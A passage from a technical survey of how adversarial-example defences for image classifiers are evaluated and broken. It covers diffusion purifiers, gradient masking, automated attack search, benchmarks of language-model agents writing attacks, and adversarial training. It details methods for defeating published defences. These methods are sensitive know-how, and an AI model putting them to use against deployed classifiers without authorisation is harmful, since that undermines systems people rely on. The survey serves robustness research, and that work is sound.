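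Randomness is the third obstacle, because each run of the purifier has a different gradient. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 69.04% with one random draw per step and 55.96% with ten, so using one draw would have overstated robustness by at least 13 points.

### Better gradients

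Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker computes the gradient through this shorter process and tests the images on the full defence. With 200 steps of PGD and 20 draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 74.38% with the adjoint method to 46.84% with the surrogate. AutoAttack with surrogate gradients was weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.60%.

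Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, a purifier that steers each denoising step towards the input image so that the result keeps its content. They tried two measures of similarity for this guidance:

| Guidance | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared pixel difference | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 74.0% | 6.9% |

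The better attack shows that guidance made the purifier much weaker, probably because guidance steers it towards an image that contains the perturbation. Under BPDA, this weakness is hidden and the three versions look equally robust.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) computes gradients through all the denoising steps without running out of memory. It stores only the intermediate images, then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time to recover the activations needed for that step's gradient. This technique, called checkpointing, gives exact gradients if each rerun matches the original step. *DiffAttack* also adds a loss that pushes the images in the denoising phase away from those at the same noise level in the noising phase, to give the attack a gradient signal partway through denoising.

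DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 40.93% to 28.13% on ImageNet at 4/255 with a ResNet-50 classifier. The CIFAR-10 figure is almost the same as Lee and Kim's, which suggests that the new loss added little.

Kang and colleagues also ran Square Attack, which left 82.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A random search that beats a gradient attack is a standard sign of masking, but here the search did worse than even the faulty adjoint attack. This check would therefore have missed an overstatement of at least 24 points. The purifier's noise also hampers a random search, because an apparent improvement may come from a lucky draw of noise rather than from the change to the image.

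### Errors in the exact gradients

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined the code behind earlier attacks and found that supposedly exact gradients were often wrong. They measured the effect of four problems on a CIFAR-10 image:

- The original run and the rerun can round the time of each step slightly differently. Over DiffPure's 100 steps, the resulting error grew as large as the gradient itself.
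- Attacks on guided purifiers ignored the influence of the input through the guidance. For GDMP, the error was more than 10,000 times as large as the true gradient.
- One attack, DiffHammer, combined images from small denoising steps with derivatives meant for larger ones.
- Most attacks averaged over 10 to 20 draws, but the average gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64.

The second error matters most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. If the gradient calculation omits the guidance term, the attacker has no useful gradient. MimicDiffusion's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. With the missing gradient restored and 128 draws, accuracy fell to 25.78%, even when the defence took a majority vote over 128 runs.

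Repairing the gradient helped much less against DiffPure when the evaluator classified each image only once, after finishing the attack. Accuracy was 48.05% after a ten-step attack with 128 draws, no lower than Lee and Kim had found. Kassis and colleagues compare this with 62.11%, which they give as Liu and colleagues' result for DiffPure. Liu and colleagues report that figure for a version of DiffPure with further training, and 55.96% for plain DiffPure. The attack therefore lowered accuracy about 8 points further than Liu and colleagues' attack did, instead of 14.

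Kassis and colleagues also dispute the idea behind these purifiers that denoising always returns a natural image. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attacker can use its exact gradient to steer it towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong. They support this with a theorem, but it does not establish how far accuracy must fall, so their argument depends on the experiments.

### One run, every run or a majority vote

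A random purifier can give the same image different labels on different runs, so its robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts. Suppose an attacked image fools the defence on a fixed share of runs. These are the chances that the defence passes three different tests:

| Share of runs fooled | One run correct | All of 11 runs correct | Majority of 11 runs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 9% | 99% |
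| 60% | 40% | Below 0.01% | 25% |

Kassis and colleagues applied the last two tests to CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a larger classifier, 256 images and up to 100 attack steps. They ran the test at every step and stopped as soon as the attack succeeded.

| Runs per test | DiffPure, all correct | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, all correct | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% | 35.2% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
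| 10 | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| 128 | 17.6% | 47.7% | 5.5% | 32.8% |

Even in the first row, the attacker gets up to 100 tries, each with new noise. This probably explains part of the gap between 35.2% and the 48.05% above, and some of the attacker's successes may be lucky draws that would not repeat. The strict test also counts ordinary mistakes against the purifier, which sometimes causes clean images to be mislabelled too. A fair comparison would apply the same test to clean images, but the clean accuracy reported alongside it, 89.1% for DiffPure, comes from single runs.

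One run is weak evidence about a single image, but the average over 512 images estimates an attacker's chance of success per attempt to within a few percentage points. Kassis and colleagues therefore go too far in calling single-run scoring statistically invalid. Single-run scoring does understate the danger when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, for example to a spam filter. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *DiffHammer*.

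The majority vote is a different defence, because the system now returns the winning label. It takes more computation, but accuracy was higher with 128 runs than with ten, even though the attacker also had a steadier gradient.

*DiffHammer* also argues that averaging gradients over all draws can mislead an attack, and that the attacker should concentrate on the vulnerable draws. Correcting the gradients mattered more than this refinement. When all ten runs had to classify an image correctly, the correction lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 22.7% to 10.2% under DiffHammer, and from 36.9% to 17.2% under a plain attack. Under the majority vote, DiffHammer with corrected gradients beat the plain attack on DiffPure by only three images out of 256, and did worse than it on GDMP.

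Kassis and colleagues then broke the majority vote with an attack that is not held to the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel. It learns a separate smoothing filter for each pixel, producing broad, gradual changes that the purifier's noise does not hide, and it limits the total change with a measure of visual similarity. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, though these figures do not show how it performs within the 8/255 limit. The attack also worked when an adversarially trained classifier stood behind DiffPure, reducing accuracy to 0.78%.

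### Does the randomness itself protect?

Liu and colleagues argue that diffusion purifiers get most of their robustness from randomness and remove perturbations poorly. When they gave the attacker the exact noise that the defence would draw, the purifiers lost most of their robustness. A version that added noise only at the start failed almost completely once the attacker knew that noise, while a version that added noise at every step failed only when the attacker knew all of it.

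Some of this protection is real, because a white-box attacker normally does not know the random draws, and a perturbation that works for only one of them is of little use. But part of DiffPure's apparent robustness was gradient masking, because its accuracy fell when the attacker used more computation. It was 55.96% against an attack with 20 steps and ten draws, and 48.93% against one with 200 steps and 20 draws.

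Randomness in the denoising steps seems to help less than an early experiment suggested. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when they made those steps deterministic. Under Lee and Kim's stronger attack, accuracy at the same noise level was 44.8% with random steps and 37.2% with deterministic ones. At twice that noise level, random steps had no advantage.

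Liu and colleagues suggest adding more randomness so that the attacker's gradients vary more and each attack needs more draws. They say this might also help because even the true average gradient may differ from the best direction for any particular draw. But raising the number of draws an attacker needs is deliberate gradient masking, and an evaluator with more computing time can overcome it. Their attack with 200 steps and 20 draws already took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 ImageNet images.

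### Newer purifiers

Other replies try to improve the cleaning itself. Lee and Kim purify each image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the last two, and combine ten such runs. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from DiffPure's 46.84% to 55.82%. They could not compute exact gradients through such a long process, so the 55.82% may overestimate the true accuracy by more than the 46.84% does.

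Liu and colleagues trained the diffusion model to remove perturbations designed to fool a classifier. Under their stronger attack, DiffPure's accuracy rose from 48.93% to 55.76% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the accuracy of a similar purifier rose only from 35.31% to 35.83%.

Using fewer denoising steps would make any of these defences easier to test. *ADBM* (2024) proposes a purifier and tests it with exact gradients and many draws. It reports that DiffPure can use fewer steps without losing much robustness if the steps are deterministic. With random steps, using fewer lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

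In May 2026, *TARO* reported that its purifier stayed substantially more robust than older purifiers under Kassis and colleagues' smoothing attack, which reduced a DiffPure variant's accuracy to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The purifier's designers ran this test themselves with 20 draws per gradient, so a test with more draws would be useful.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents read as images. Its attack differentiates exactly through every denoising step and averages over random draws. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the original attack was too short for the second. At a budget of 128/255, the two purifiers still kept 30% and 35% accuracy. Such a large budget should leave a purifier little of the original image to recover, which is another reason to suspect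 that the attack was too weak, unless guessing would score about as well.

### Purifiers and adversarial training

Lee and Kim compared purifiers with adversarial training at equal budgets. The table shows the best adversarially trained network in each of their comparisons. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training: clean, robust | DiffPure: clean, robust | Lee and Kim's purifier: clean, robust |
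|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5%, 66.0% | 90.1%, 46.8% | 90.2%, 55.8% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 94.2%, 60.9% | 97.9%, 34.3% | 95.6%, 49.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.9%, 39.1% | 71.5%, 38.7% | 70.7%, 42.2% |

The purifiers have higher clean accuracy than the adversarially trained networks, but on the two smaller datasets they are at least ten points less robust. The training data for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network included generated images, which is another way to use a generative model in a defence.

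The purifier's lead on ImageNet would probably disappear under a longer attack, because that test used only 20 steps. Liu and colleagues lowered another ImageNet purifier's accuracy from 46.92% to 35.31% by increasing the attack from 20 steps and ten draws to 200 steps and 20 draws. In Kassis and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, DiffPure and GDMP kept only 30% to 33% accuracy with a majority vote over eight runs.

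Combining purification with adversarial training does not help either, although Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Under Lee and Kim's attack, a classifier with 69.0% robust accuracy fell to 58.2% when they put a purifier in front of it, and to 53.0% when they doubled the noise level.

Adversarial training requires extra computation only before deployment, and the finished network then classifies an image in a single pass. A purifier runs the diffusion model many times for every image. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure runs it 100 times, and Lee and Kim's purifier runs it 4,700 times, counting all ten runs it combines. Kassis and colleagues measured 5.3 seconds to purify one CIFAR-10 image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, or about 0.2 seconds per copy when they processed 128 copies together. None of these studies compares the two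 approaches at equal total computation, but the purifiers use far more computation per classified image and are still less robust on CIFAR-10.

Purifiers might still be worth using if they resisted attacks that adversarial training does not prepare for. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had 55.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values, compared with 4.8% for a network adversarially trained on l-infinity attacks. However, Kassis and colleagues found that StAdv with correct gradients could defeat every purifier they tested, even when the defence used a majority vote, though it visibly distorted the ImageNet pictures.

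## Automating the attack

Most of the re-evaluations described so far depended on an expert to read the defence's code, work out why the original attack had failed, and write a better one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied. But their attacks used only known techniques, so a program could try combinations of these until one works.

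### Searching over known techniques

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built such a program. It needs the defence's code but no human account of how the defence works, and it searches in four steps:

1. Make a copy of the defence that is easier to attack. The program tries BPDA stand-ins for the components, then tries removing each layer whose input and output have the same size. It judges a copy by attacking it with Auto-PGD and testing the resulting images on the real defence.
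2. Try 64 candidate attacks on 100 images. Each candidate combines a method (such as PGD, FAB or Square Attack) with its settings and a loss, and the results so far guide the choice of the next candidate.
3. Keep the best 16 candidates and rerun them on 200 images, then keep the best four and rerun them on 400. The winner joins the final attack.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the images that survived, until the final attack is a sequence of three.

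Yao and colleagues compared the search with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models. They added BPDA to AutoAttack so that non-differentiable components would not stop it. The search lowered accuracy by at least 3 percentage points more than AutoAttack on ten models, and by up to 50.8 points. The budget is 8/255 or 0.03 in these examples, except for k-winners-take-all, where it is 4/255:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Search | Search with a larger allowance |
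|---|---|---|---|
| Five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench | 57.1% to 62.8% | Within 0.1 points of AutoAttack | – |
| One of these five with random rotation added | 49.5% | 42.0% | – |
| Weak network with JPEG compression and a distorted output | 15.3% | 5.2% | – |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 64.9% | 63.6% | 17.7% |
| Classifier with a detector (Stutz and colleagues) | 77.6% | 39.5% | 26.9% |

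In the third row, the search did what an expert would do, which was mostly to delete the layer that distorted the output. Without the added components, the weak network had 5.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. The ten extra points with them came from gradient masking.

The two largest gains needed more than the standard settings. For k-winners-take-all, Yao and colleagues raised the time limit to 30 seconds per image for each attack, and the final attack took 38 hours, compared with 2.6 for AutoAttack. For the detector, they allowed a sequence of eight attacks. They report that the attacks they found often ran about twice as fast as AutoAttack, but with search time included, all 24 evaluations took longer.

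The search also selected the more effective stand-in for each defence, so an evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which will work. For thermometer encoding, a small network trained to imitate the encoding reduced accuracy to 3.7%, compared with 18.5% for the identity function. For JPEG compression, the identity function worked best.

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the gains were negligible. Yao and colleagues describe a similar result for an earlier tool, Composite Adversarial Attacks, which searched only for good sequences of attacks and beat AutoAttack by at most 1 point on such networks. Tests on these networks are therefore weak evidence of how well a tool handles masked gradients. Talluri tested AUTO-ART on ten RobustBench models with robust accuracies from 43.2% to 70.7%, but that leaderboard restricts entry to exclude defences that only obstruct gradients.

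Three comparisons with hand-made attacks are more informative:

- Against the classifier with a detector, its designers' best attack left 31.6% accuracy. The search did worse with three attacks (39.5%) and better with eight (26.9%).
- Against another k-winners-take-all network, the hand-made attack left 0.16%. Yao and colleagues removed that attack's method from their program to see whether it could find another route, and it reached 2.3%.
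- Against the detector that counts attack steps, the hand-made attack left 0% and the search left 3.1%. The search had picked a rather weak version of PGD, which worked because it did not make the classifier suspiciously confident.

So the search came close to the experts each time, but Yao and colleagues had taken its building blocks from published attacks, which had already broken some of the defences in the test. The results show that a program can often pick the right known technique, but not that it could defeat a defence that requires a new one. Picking the right technique is still useful, because choosing badly was the usual fault in the original evaluations. Yao and colleagues accept this limit and expected experts to keep inventing attacks and adding them to the program, so they disagree with Tramèr and colleagues less than it first appears.

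### Agents that read the code

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs and use their output to choose its next step. Unlike a fixed search, it can read a defence's code, guess why an attack is failing, and write a new one. Tramèr and Carlini, who both worked on the 2020 study, later helped build a test of whether agents can do this.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) began with over 600,000 preprints and narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of these would not run even after a few hours of work, often because they needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions. The remaining 46 papers provide 51 implementations, because some propose several defences and some defences have several versions. The benchmark adds 24 implementations from a self-study course that re-implements known defences as simply as possible.

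The agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return 1,000 altered images. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.3 on MNIST. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

This rule makes a score of 100% impossible, because some of the 51 defences really are robust. One is a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights. A network trained this way kept 60.0% accuracy under Yao and colleagues' search, which is above the threshold of half the clean accuracy, since that threshold is at most 50%. The rule also excludes partial successes, such as an attack that lowered one defence's accuracy from 85.3% to 48.3%.

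Asking a model to write the whole attack at once never worked, even with eight tries per defence. Carlini and colleagues therefore divided the task into four stages. The best agent on the published defences used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and this is how far it got:

| Stage | Defences that passed | Defences lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 of 51 | 20 |
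| Make the computation differentiable | 22 | 9 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 | 9 |
| Extend it to an iterative attack that breaks the defence | 11 | 2 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage. Many defences alter the image with complicated Python code that is hard to convert into operations a neural-network library can trace. With some randomised defences, the agent had a correct version but did not recognise that it was correct, because the outputs differed from run to run.

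Obfuscated gradients caused most of the later failures. Failures at the second stage nearly always involved a non-differentiable step for which the agent found no smooth replacement. At the third, the agent had a useless gradient. In one case it wrapped the difficult step in code that returned the sum of the input pixels as the derivative. The program ran without errors, but the "gradient" was unrelated to what the classifier computed. At the last stage, PGD sometimes followed a gradient that did not lead to an adversarial example, and the agent never found the right fix.

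Several defences from earlier sections are in the benchmark, which allows a rough comparison with experts. The implementations and settings may differ between the last two columns:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the best agent | Accuracy under the best hand-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Detector that counts attack steps | 49.1% | 36.4% | 0% |
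| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | Under 5% |
| Class prototypes | 94.0% | No working attack | Under 0.5% |
| "Ensemble everything everywhere" | 85.2% | 83.7% | 11.3% |

The agents also reduced MagNet's accuracy from 71.1% to 0.1%, and they broke the first and third versions of Sabre but not the second. No agent broke EMPIR. The agents' failure against the class-prototype defence probably had little to do with understanding attacks, because AutoAttack reduces that defence's accuracy to 0.0% without any adaptation, so running the code and calling a standard library would have been enough.

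No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions it does not have. Of the 24 teaching versions, whose code is short and clean, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the published defences.

Published attacks had already broken some of these defences, so a model might have seen those attacks during training. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this mattered, because success rates were low and improved little even when they gave the agent the paper describing the attack. Both reasons are based on the models of that time, and a later model that scores much higher may be better at using what it has read. Its results would be more convincing on defences that nobody has yet broken.

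### Later figures

Scores had risen by July 2025, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented *AutoAdvExBench* at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference:

| Agent | Published defences broken | Teaching versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| All agents together | 37% | 87% |

The newer model broke only one more of the teaching versions than the older model did, but more than twice as many of the published defences. A test that used only the teaching versions would have shown almost none of this progress.

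These figures are for models released by mid 2025. As of early December 2026, no results for newer models on this benchmark appear to have been published, nor any other reports of newer agents breaking defences of image classifiers. The benchmark's public page of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its newest model in March 2026. Agents have since become far better at long software tasks, and getting old code to run was the largest obstacle in the first test, so the 37% is probably well below what current agents could do. It is not yet known whether they have also learned to repair a masked gradient, but a rerun could show this.

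### What cheap attacks would change for authors and reviewers

In the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that progress on small perturbations has been slow, and that poor evaluations have often held it back. One reason is that few people check other researchers' defences. Carlini and colleagues found 1,652 papers that seemed to propose or discuss defences, but counted only just over thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers also gain little from breaking a single defence, because the field usually treats an attack as a contribution only if it reveals a new kind of failure or breaks many defences at once.

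An agent doesn't need that reward, and early agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in model fees. At that price, authors could attack their own defence before submitting it, reviewers could repeat the attack, and someone could retest every older defence whenever a better model appeared.

Reviewers would have to treat successes and failures differently. A successful attack produces images, and anyone can check them by measuring the largest change to each one and running the defence on them again. This check doesn't require trusting the agent, and it catches budget errors like the one in the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere". If the defence is randomised, the reviewer should classify the images again with fresh random draws. The reviewer should also confirm that the agent attacked the intended version of the defence, because Carlini and colleagues warn that some implementations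 in their benchmark may be simplified or poorly tuned. They do not regard a success in the benchmark as a definitive break.

A failed attack by an agent is weak evidence that a defence is robust. In March 2025, a reviewer who relied on these agents would have accepted error-correcting codes, class prototypes and EMPIR, though experts had broken all three five years earlier. The reviewer would at least need to read the agent's log to see whether the agent attacked the defence competently or never got the code to run.

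Authors could remove much of that uncertainty by releasing code that runs on current libraries, takes an image and returns class scores. This would help human attackers just as much, because few of the 211 defences still ran. It would also remove the stage at which the best early agent failed on 20 of its 51 cases. The code would still need checking, since a single wrong line made Sabre look robust.

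Attacks that are easy to run also give authors a new way to mislead themselves. An author who runs the same agent after every change, and keeps the version it fails to break, selects for whatever defeats that agent. That version may be robust, or it may mask its gradient in a way the agent cannot repair. AutoAttack carries the same risk, which is why Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran it only at the end. A reviewer can reduce the risk by waiting until the code is final, then using a different agent or a newer model that the authors could not have tuned against.

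## Defences that have kept robustness under adaptive attack

Nearly all the image classifiers that have kept substantial accuracy under strong adaptive attacks have done so through adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it. A smaller group comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction.

### Why adversarial training passes the tests

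In their 2018 audit, Athalye and colleagues reported 47% accuracy for PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They thought the defence's gradients were not obfuscated because their gradient attacks succeeded on many images and because Mądry and colleagues had already run all the tests for signs of masking.

Eight years of stronger attacks have lowered that figure only to 44.0%. Newer networks behave similarly. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 that Gonçalves and colleagues used as a baseline had 57.0% accuracy under FGSM, 49.1% under 20 steps of PGD, 47.5% under 100 steps and 44.3% under AutoAttack. The short PGD attack therefore overstated its robustness by about five points, compared with about 50 for the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network. *MemLoss* (2025), which reuses old adversarial examples during training, reports that more attack steps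 or restarts barely lowered accuracy.

The gradients probably stay informative because the training depends on them. An update makes the network more robust only if PGD has found an image that raises the loss. In principle, training could instead lower the training loss by making such images harder for PGD to find, as happens in one-step training. But to do this against a ten-step search from a random start, it would have to distort the loss over much of the permitted region, not just near the original image. The unstable TRADES runs show that this can happen.

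This robustness is also narrow. Athalye and colleagues warned that training only on l-infinity attacks gives limited protection against attacks under other norms. The low accuracy of such a network against shifted pixels, mentioned in the comparison with DiffPure, is an example.

### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has left, which can come from an adaptive attack. Its maintainers welcome such attacks so that new defences do not become fitted to AutoAttack. These are some of the adversarially trained networks on its CIFAR-10 list at 8/255, as of April 2026, with approximate sizes:

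| Network | Year | Weights | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 2018 | 46 million | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 2021 | 11 million | 100 million | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2023 | 37 million | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 267 million | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
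| WideResNet-82-8 | 2024 | 79 million | 300 million | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 365 million | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the later networks were also trained on images from generative models. The 2021 network has a quarter of the weights of the 2018 one, and its robust accuracy is 14 points higher. Better training methods contributed too, so the extra images may not explain the whole gain.

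For most networks on the list, the lowest known accuracy is the same as the accuracy under AutoAttack or within a few tenths of a point of it. The gap exceeds half a point for only four of the 98 defended networks, and all four have an unusual component that can interfere with the gradient. One uses k-winners-take-all. Another adds a differential-equation solver to an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy was 71.3% under AutoAttack but 64.2% on adversarial images transferred from the original network.

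The other two use MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a finished network. Where an internal signal is close to its average value, the operation replaces it with the average. This is meant to discard small changes that matter more to an attacker than to the classification. It also makes the function flat around the average, like the staircase described earlier, so an attacker needs BPDA:

| Network before MeanSparse | Original network, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
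|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

The CIFAR-100 figures are from RobustBench's separate list for that dataset. In all three cases, the apparent gain came from masking, and the network was slightly less robust than before. MeanSparse is still at the top when networks are sorted by AutoAttack accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones, also has it at the top.

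### ImageNet, and the loss of clean accuracy

The ImageNet record is less certain for the same reason. At 4/255, Bunzel ranks a Swin-L transformer (about 200 million weights) with MeanSparse first, at 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues list the same network at 58.9% robust accuracy. A BPDA correction like those on CIFAR may explain the difference. Before MeanSparse appeared, the best ImageNet network had 59.6% robust accuracy, so a figure just below 60% is safer than 62.1%. Extra data played little part, since 29 of the 30 ImageNet networks used none.

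Bunzel found no network on the leaderboard from after 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting their networks.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same design, or a similar design when no figure existed for the same one, and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons across all datasets used a similar design. The loss is smaller for the best CIFAR-10 networks. The ten with the highest robust accuracy average 93.7% on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

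### How far more computation would go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the 73.7% network after studying how robustness grows with size and data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

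N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, B, α and β are positive constants, so the first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains no matter how large they get. In the full version, B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are.

The formula helped make better use of computation. The earlier record holder, WideResNet-70-16, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training computation, the much smaller WideResNet-82-8 could be trained on more images and was about one point more robust. It also takes less than a third of the computation to run.

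But the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics cards. The 73.7% network took a little over 10^21. Both figures are rough because they extrapolate across almost nine orders of magnitude, and they assume today's network designs and training methods. The more reliable conclusion is that a few more doublings of computation will add only a few percentage points.

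Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. The three people scored about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions of the same images, so blurry originals explain only some of their errors.

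Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid. Most were ambiguous, but 39% showed a different class clearly enough to mislead a majority of the three people as well as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The corrected figure is slightly too high, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes. The three people were also on the research team.

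This is better evidence than Fort's two altered pictures that 8/255 is sometimes too large a budget on CIFAR-10. But invalid images can't explain why a defence's accuracy falls to 11%, because only about 7% of the test images were invalid. Attacks on less robust networks also tend to change an image's meaning less, because small, meaningless patterns are enough to fool these networks.

### Penalties on the gradient

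Instead of training on attacked images, a defender can train the network to respond less to small changes. The simplest method adds a penalty to the loss:

L(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss were exactly linear around the image, the worst perturbation within an l-infinity budget would raise it by ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A shorter gradient would then mean a smaller rise.

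The trouble is that a network can shorten this gradient without becoming more robust. Let g be the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. If g is linear near the image, the smallest l-infinity change that fools the classifier is

g / ‖∇ₓg‖₁

In a two-class network with g = 10 and ‖∇ₓg‖₁ = 500, an attacker needs a change of g/‖∇ₓg‖₁ = 0.02, or about 5/255. If training makes all the logits 100 times larger, the softmax saturates and the penalty disappears, but the attacker still needs a change of 1,000/50,000 = 0.02. If training instead halved ‖∇ₓg‖₁ and left g at 10, the attacker would need 0.04. Rescaling the logits does not change this ratio, so an evaluator can measure it to tell whether training made the gradient smaller or only hid it.

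The ratio is reliable only if the function stays close to linear as far as the edge of the budget. Some penalties therefore target non-linearity, measured as

γ = the maximum over all δ within the budget of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x) |

γ is the largest error from predicting the loss with the gradient at the original image. Its definition implies that the loss under attack is at most L(x) + max |δ · ∇ₓL(x)| + γ, so a defender can limit the damage by making all three terms small. In the earlier example of a rippled loss, t − 0.02 · sin(100t), the gradient at the image predicts a fall of 1 by the edge of the budget, but the loss rises by about 1, so γ is about 2. A penalty on the length of the gradient would miss this problem because a slope of −1 has the same length as the underlying slope of +1.

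A related method penalises curvature, by comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance away. Another trains the network so that its gradients look like natural images, without requiring them to be small. RobustBench gives these results on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255:

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
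| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on non-linearity | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.3% | 52.8% |
| Penalty on curvature | ResNet-18 | 83.1% | 38.5% |
| Gradients that look like images | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.8% | 0.3% |

The penalty on non-linearity did about as well as the best adversarial training of its time without extra data. The two methods are closely related, since the defender must search for the δ that maximises γ, much as PGD searches for the δ that maximises the loss. The curvature penalty improved robustness less, though it was tested on a smaller network. The method that changed only how the gradients looked gave almost no robustness, which is further evidence against judging robustness by the look of a gradient.

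### Ensembles of adversarially trained networks

If every member of an ensemble is adversarially trained, the ensemble's robustness no longer depends on its members failing on different images. The question is then whether the ensemble is more robust than a single network that takes as much compute to run.

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (*Strength in Numbers*, 2018) compared two ways of building such an ensemble. In the first, each network trains against attacks on itself, and the defender averages the networks' outputs afterwards. In the second, the attack targets the averaged output during training, and all the networks learn from the resulting images together. They found that the gain in robustness came from training the ensemble as one model, which also worked better than a single larger network at the same computational budget.

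The first half of that finding is expected, because separate training never exposes the ensemble members to the perturbations that a joint attack produces. The second half may no longer hold, because the comparison predates AutoAttack and training sets of hundreds of millions of generated images, and designers have since become much better at balancing a network's size against its data.

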